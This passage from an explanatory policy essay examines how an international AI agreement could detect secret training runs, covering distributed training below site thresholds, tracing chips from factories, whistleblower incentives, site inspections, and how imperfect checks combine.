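A government could easily accept a 30% loss of speed, the figure Scher and Thiergart use as an illustration. The run in the example would then need about 21,000 chips instead of 16,000, or 1,050 chips and little more than 1 MW at each of 20 sites. Even if distributed training doubled the number of chips, each site would have 1,600 and draw about 2 MW, still less than the largest facility that Clymer's software missed.

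Scattered training weakens any rule that defines a violation by the size of a site. A state may be able to train a large model by dividing the work among twenty small sites, though it could not test a large bomb by setting off a twentieth of it at each. Scher and Thiergart compare this to splitting up a financial transaction to stay below a reporting limit. An agreement can instead count all the chips that work on the same task together, as MIRI's draft does, but inspectors would still have to know about the sites.

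The search would also be much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The number above 1 MW must be in between. For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would concentrate more on tracking chips than on tracking data centres, though they recommend both.

### Tracing the chips

Dividing a run among 20 buildings doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 21,000 H100s would cost about $650 million. A purchase of that size leaves traces in the records of banks, customs offices and manufacturers. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's chip imports with what its declared data centres need. They cite Blue Lantern, an American arms export programme in which officials check buyers before issuing a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Suppliers of other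 specialised data centre equipment also have records.

Public records already account for most chips, though not precisely enough to rule out a hidden training run. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained total to about a million.

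That is still almost 50 times as many as the example run requires. The run's 21,000 chips are about 0.1% of the world total, so records alone could rule it out only if they accounted for 99.9% of all chips. The AI Futures Project hopes to find 98.5%, which would leave about 300,000 missing, enough for 14 such runs at once. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue covers only large data centres and gives locations for about 15% of the chips.

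New chips are much easier to follow because few companies besides TSMC can make them. Only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to watch. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of printing machines, and compare this with the output it reports.

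Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre, and a registry would record its owner. Each chip needs an identity that nobody can transfer to another chip. Many chips have a secret digital key, but Harack and colleagues also mention a much simpler method, in which inspectors glue glitter to the chip, photograph the random pattern, and compare the chip with the photograph on a later visit.

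If this system worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Hidden sites' power needs would also fall more slowly, because their owners couldn't replace old chips with more efficient ones. Only better algorithms would reduce the power needed, so the 16 MW site would take about 2.5 years to fall below 1 MW instead of 1.8.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working at lower thresholds than the search for hidden sites does, but they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. Each would need access to chip factories that the other regards as strategic assets, and a missed factory could supply hidden sites for years.

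### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A secret training run also needs people. Baker and colleagues counted the names that companies listed in their reports on earlier models.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies used different definitions, and the lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. A run spread over 20 sites would need more of them. Suppose 287 people know about it, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

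1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

The chance that at least one person speaks up falls to 26% if only 30 people know and each has a 1% chance of doing so. It is 25% if 287 people know but each has only a 0.1% chance. Loyalty and fear therefore matter as much as the number of people involved.

Governments can try to raise those chances. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise false statements, and giving them regular in-person meetings with inspectors. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

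American law protected those whistleblowers, but an engineer who reported a secret project to a foreign government might endanger their whole family. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which each employee enters a neutral, secure place and answers one yes-or-no question, and inspectors see only the combined result. The state could still choose loyal staff, withhold information from others or threaten employees beforehand. Harack and colleagues conclude that such programmes may work for academic research in open societies, but not for military or secret government projects.

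Interviews may also reveal a violation by accident, when several people give inconsistent accounts. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow list to protect other secrets, and they advise against developing better lie detectors, which governments could abuse. Even if AI systems took over the engineering, people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centres, so there would still be people to interview.

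National intelligence services can look for undeclared data centres without the host country's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these services instead of finding them itself. Smaller members of an AI agreement could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have a strong reason to report the other's violations, but they would find it harder to judge whether an accusation was true.

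### Inspecting a suspect site

A visit can settle many such accusations. Inspectors who know the address can find a cluster of almost any size, including a single server, if the host lets them into every room. Iraq's hidden work at Tuwaitha shows why they need that access. Baker and colleagues also suggest inspecting new data centres during construction, when concealed spaces are easier to notice. Sensors near a building can pick up vibrations from fans and cooling equipment, which may help with suspected underground sites. But they have to be close by, so they are only practical for checking places already under suspicion.

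Inspections without good leads would take too long. If 20 teams each visited one site a day, they could cover 1,325 data centres in about ten weeks, but 30,000 would take more than four years. Most visits would also find no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre electricity went to computing other than AI. Some of those sites handle a government's secret communications, so their owners would object to visits that had little chance of finding a violation.

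### How weak checks combine

None of these methods is reliable enough alone, but several together can be. Harack and colleagues give an example with two checks. A cheat has a 20% chance of escaping one and a 5% chance of escaping the other. If the checks are independent, the chance of escaping both is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

The calculation fails if the same circumstance can defeat both. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the violation takes place at sites too small for either method to notice. The chance of escape is then at least 4%. If the checks are independent in all other cases, and each still has the same overall failure rate as before, the total is

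0.04 + (0.16 × 0.01) / 0.96 ≈ 0.042, or 4.2%

That is four times the first answer. If everything that escapes the better check also escapes the weaker one, the weaker check adds nothing and the total is 5%.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent. This is reasonable for a large site, since a data centre that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. But both methods work less well on small sites, so they could easily miss the same scattered training. Chip records and whistleblowers are better complements to satellites because they don't depend on the size of a building. They may also share a weakness, since a government running a secret project may control both its chip factories and its staff.

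More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose two methods each wrongly flag 1% of 30,000 innocent data centres, and their errors are independent. If one flag triggers an inspection, inspectors would visit about 600 innocent sites. If they require both flags, they would visit only about three, but they would miss 24% of violations instead of 1%, given the escape rates above.

Baker and colleagues suggest that governments respond to ambiguous evidence in stages, first asking for clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, and only then demanding more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown. One flag could justify asking about a building's electricity bill or chip purchases, and a second could justify a visit.
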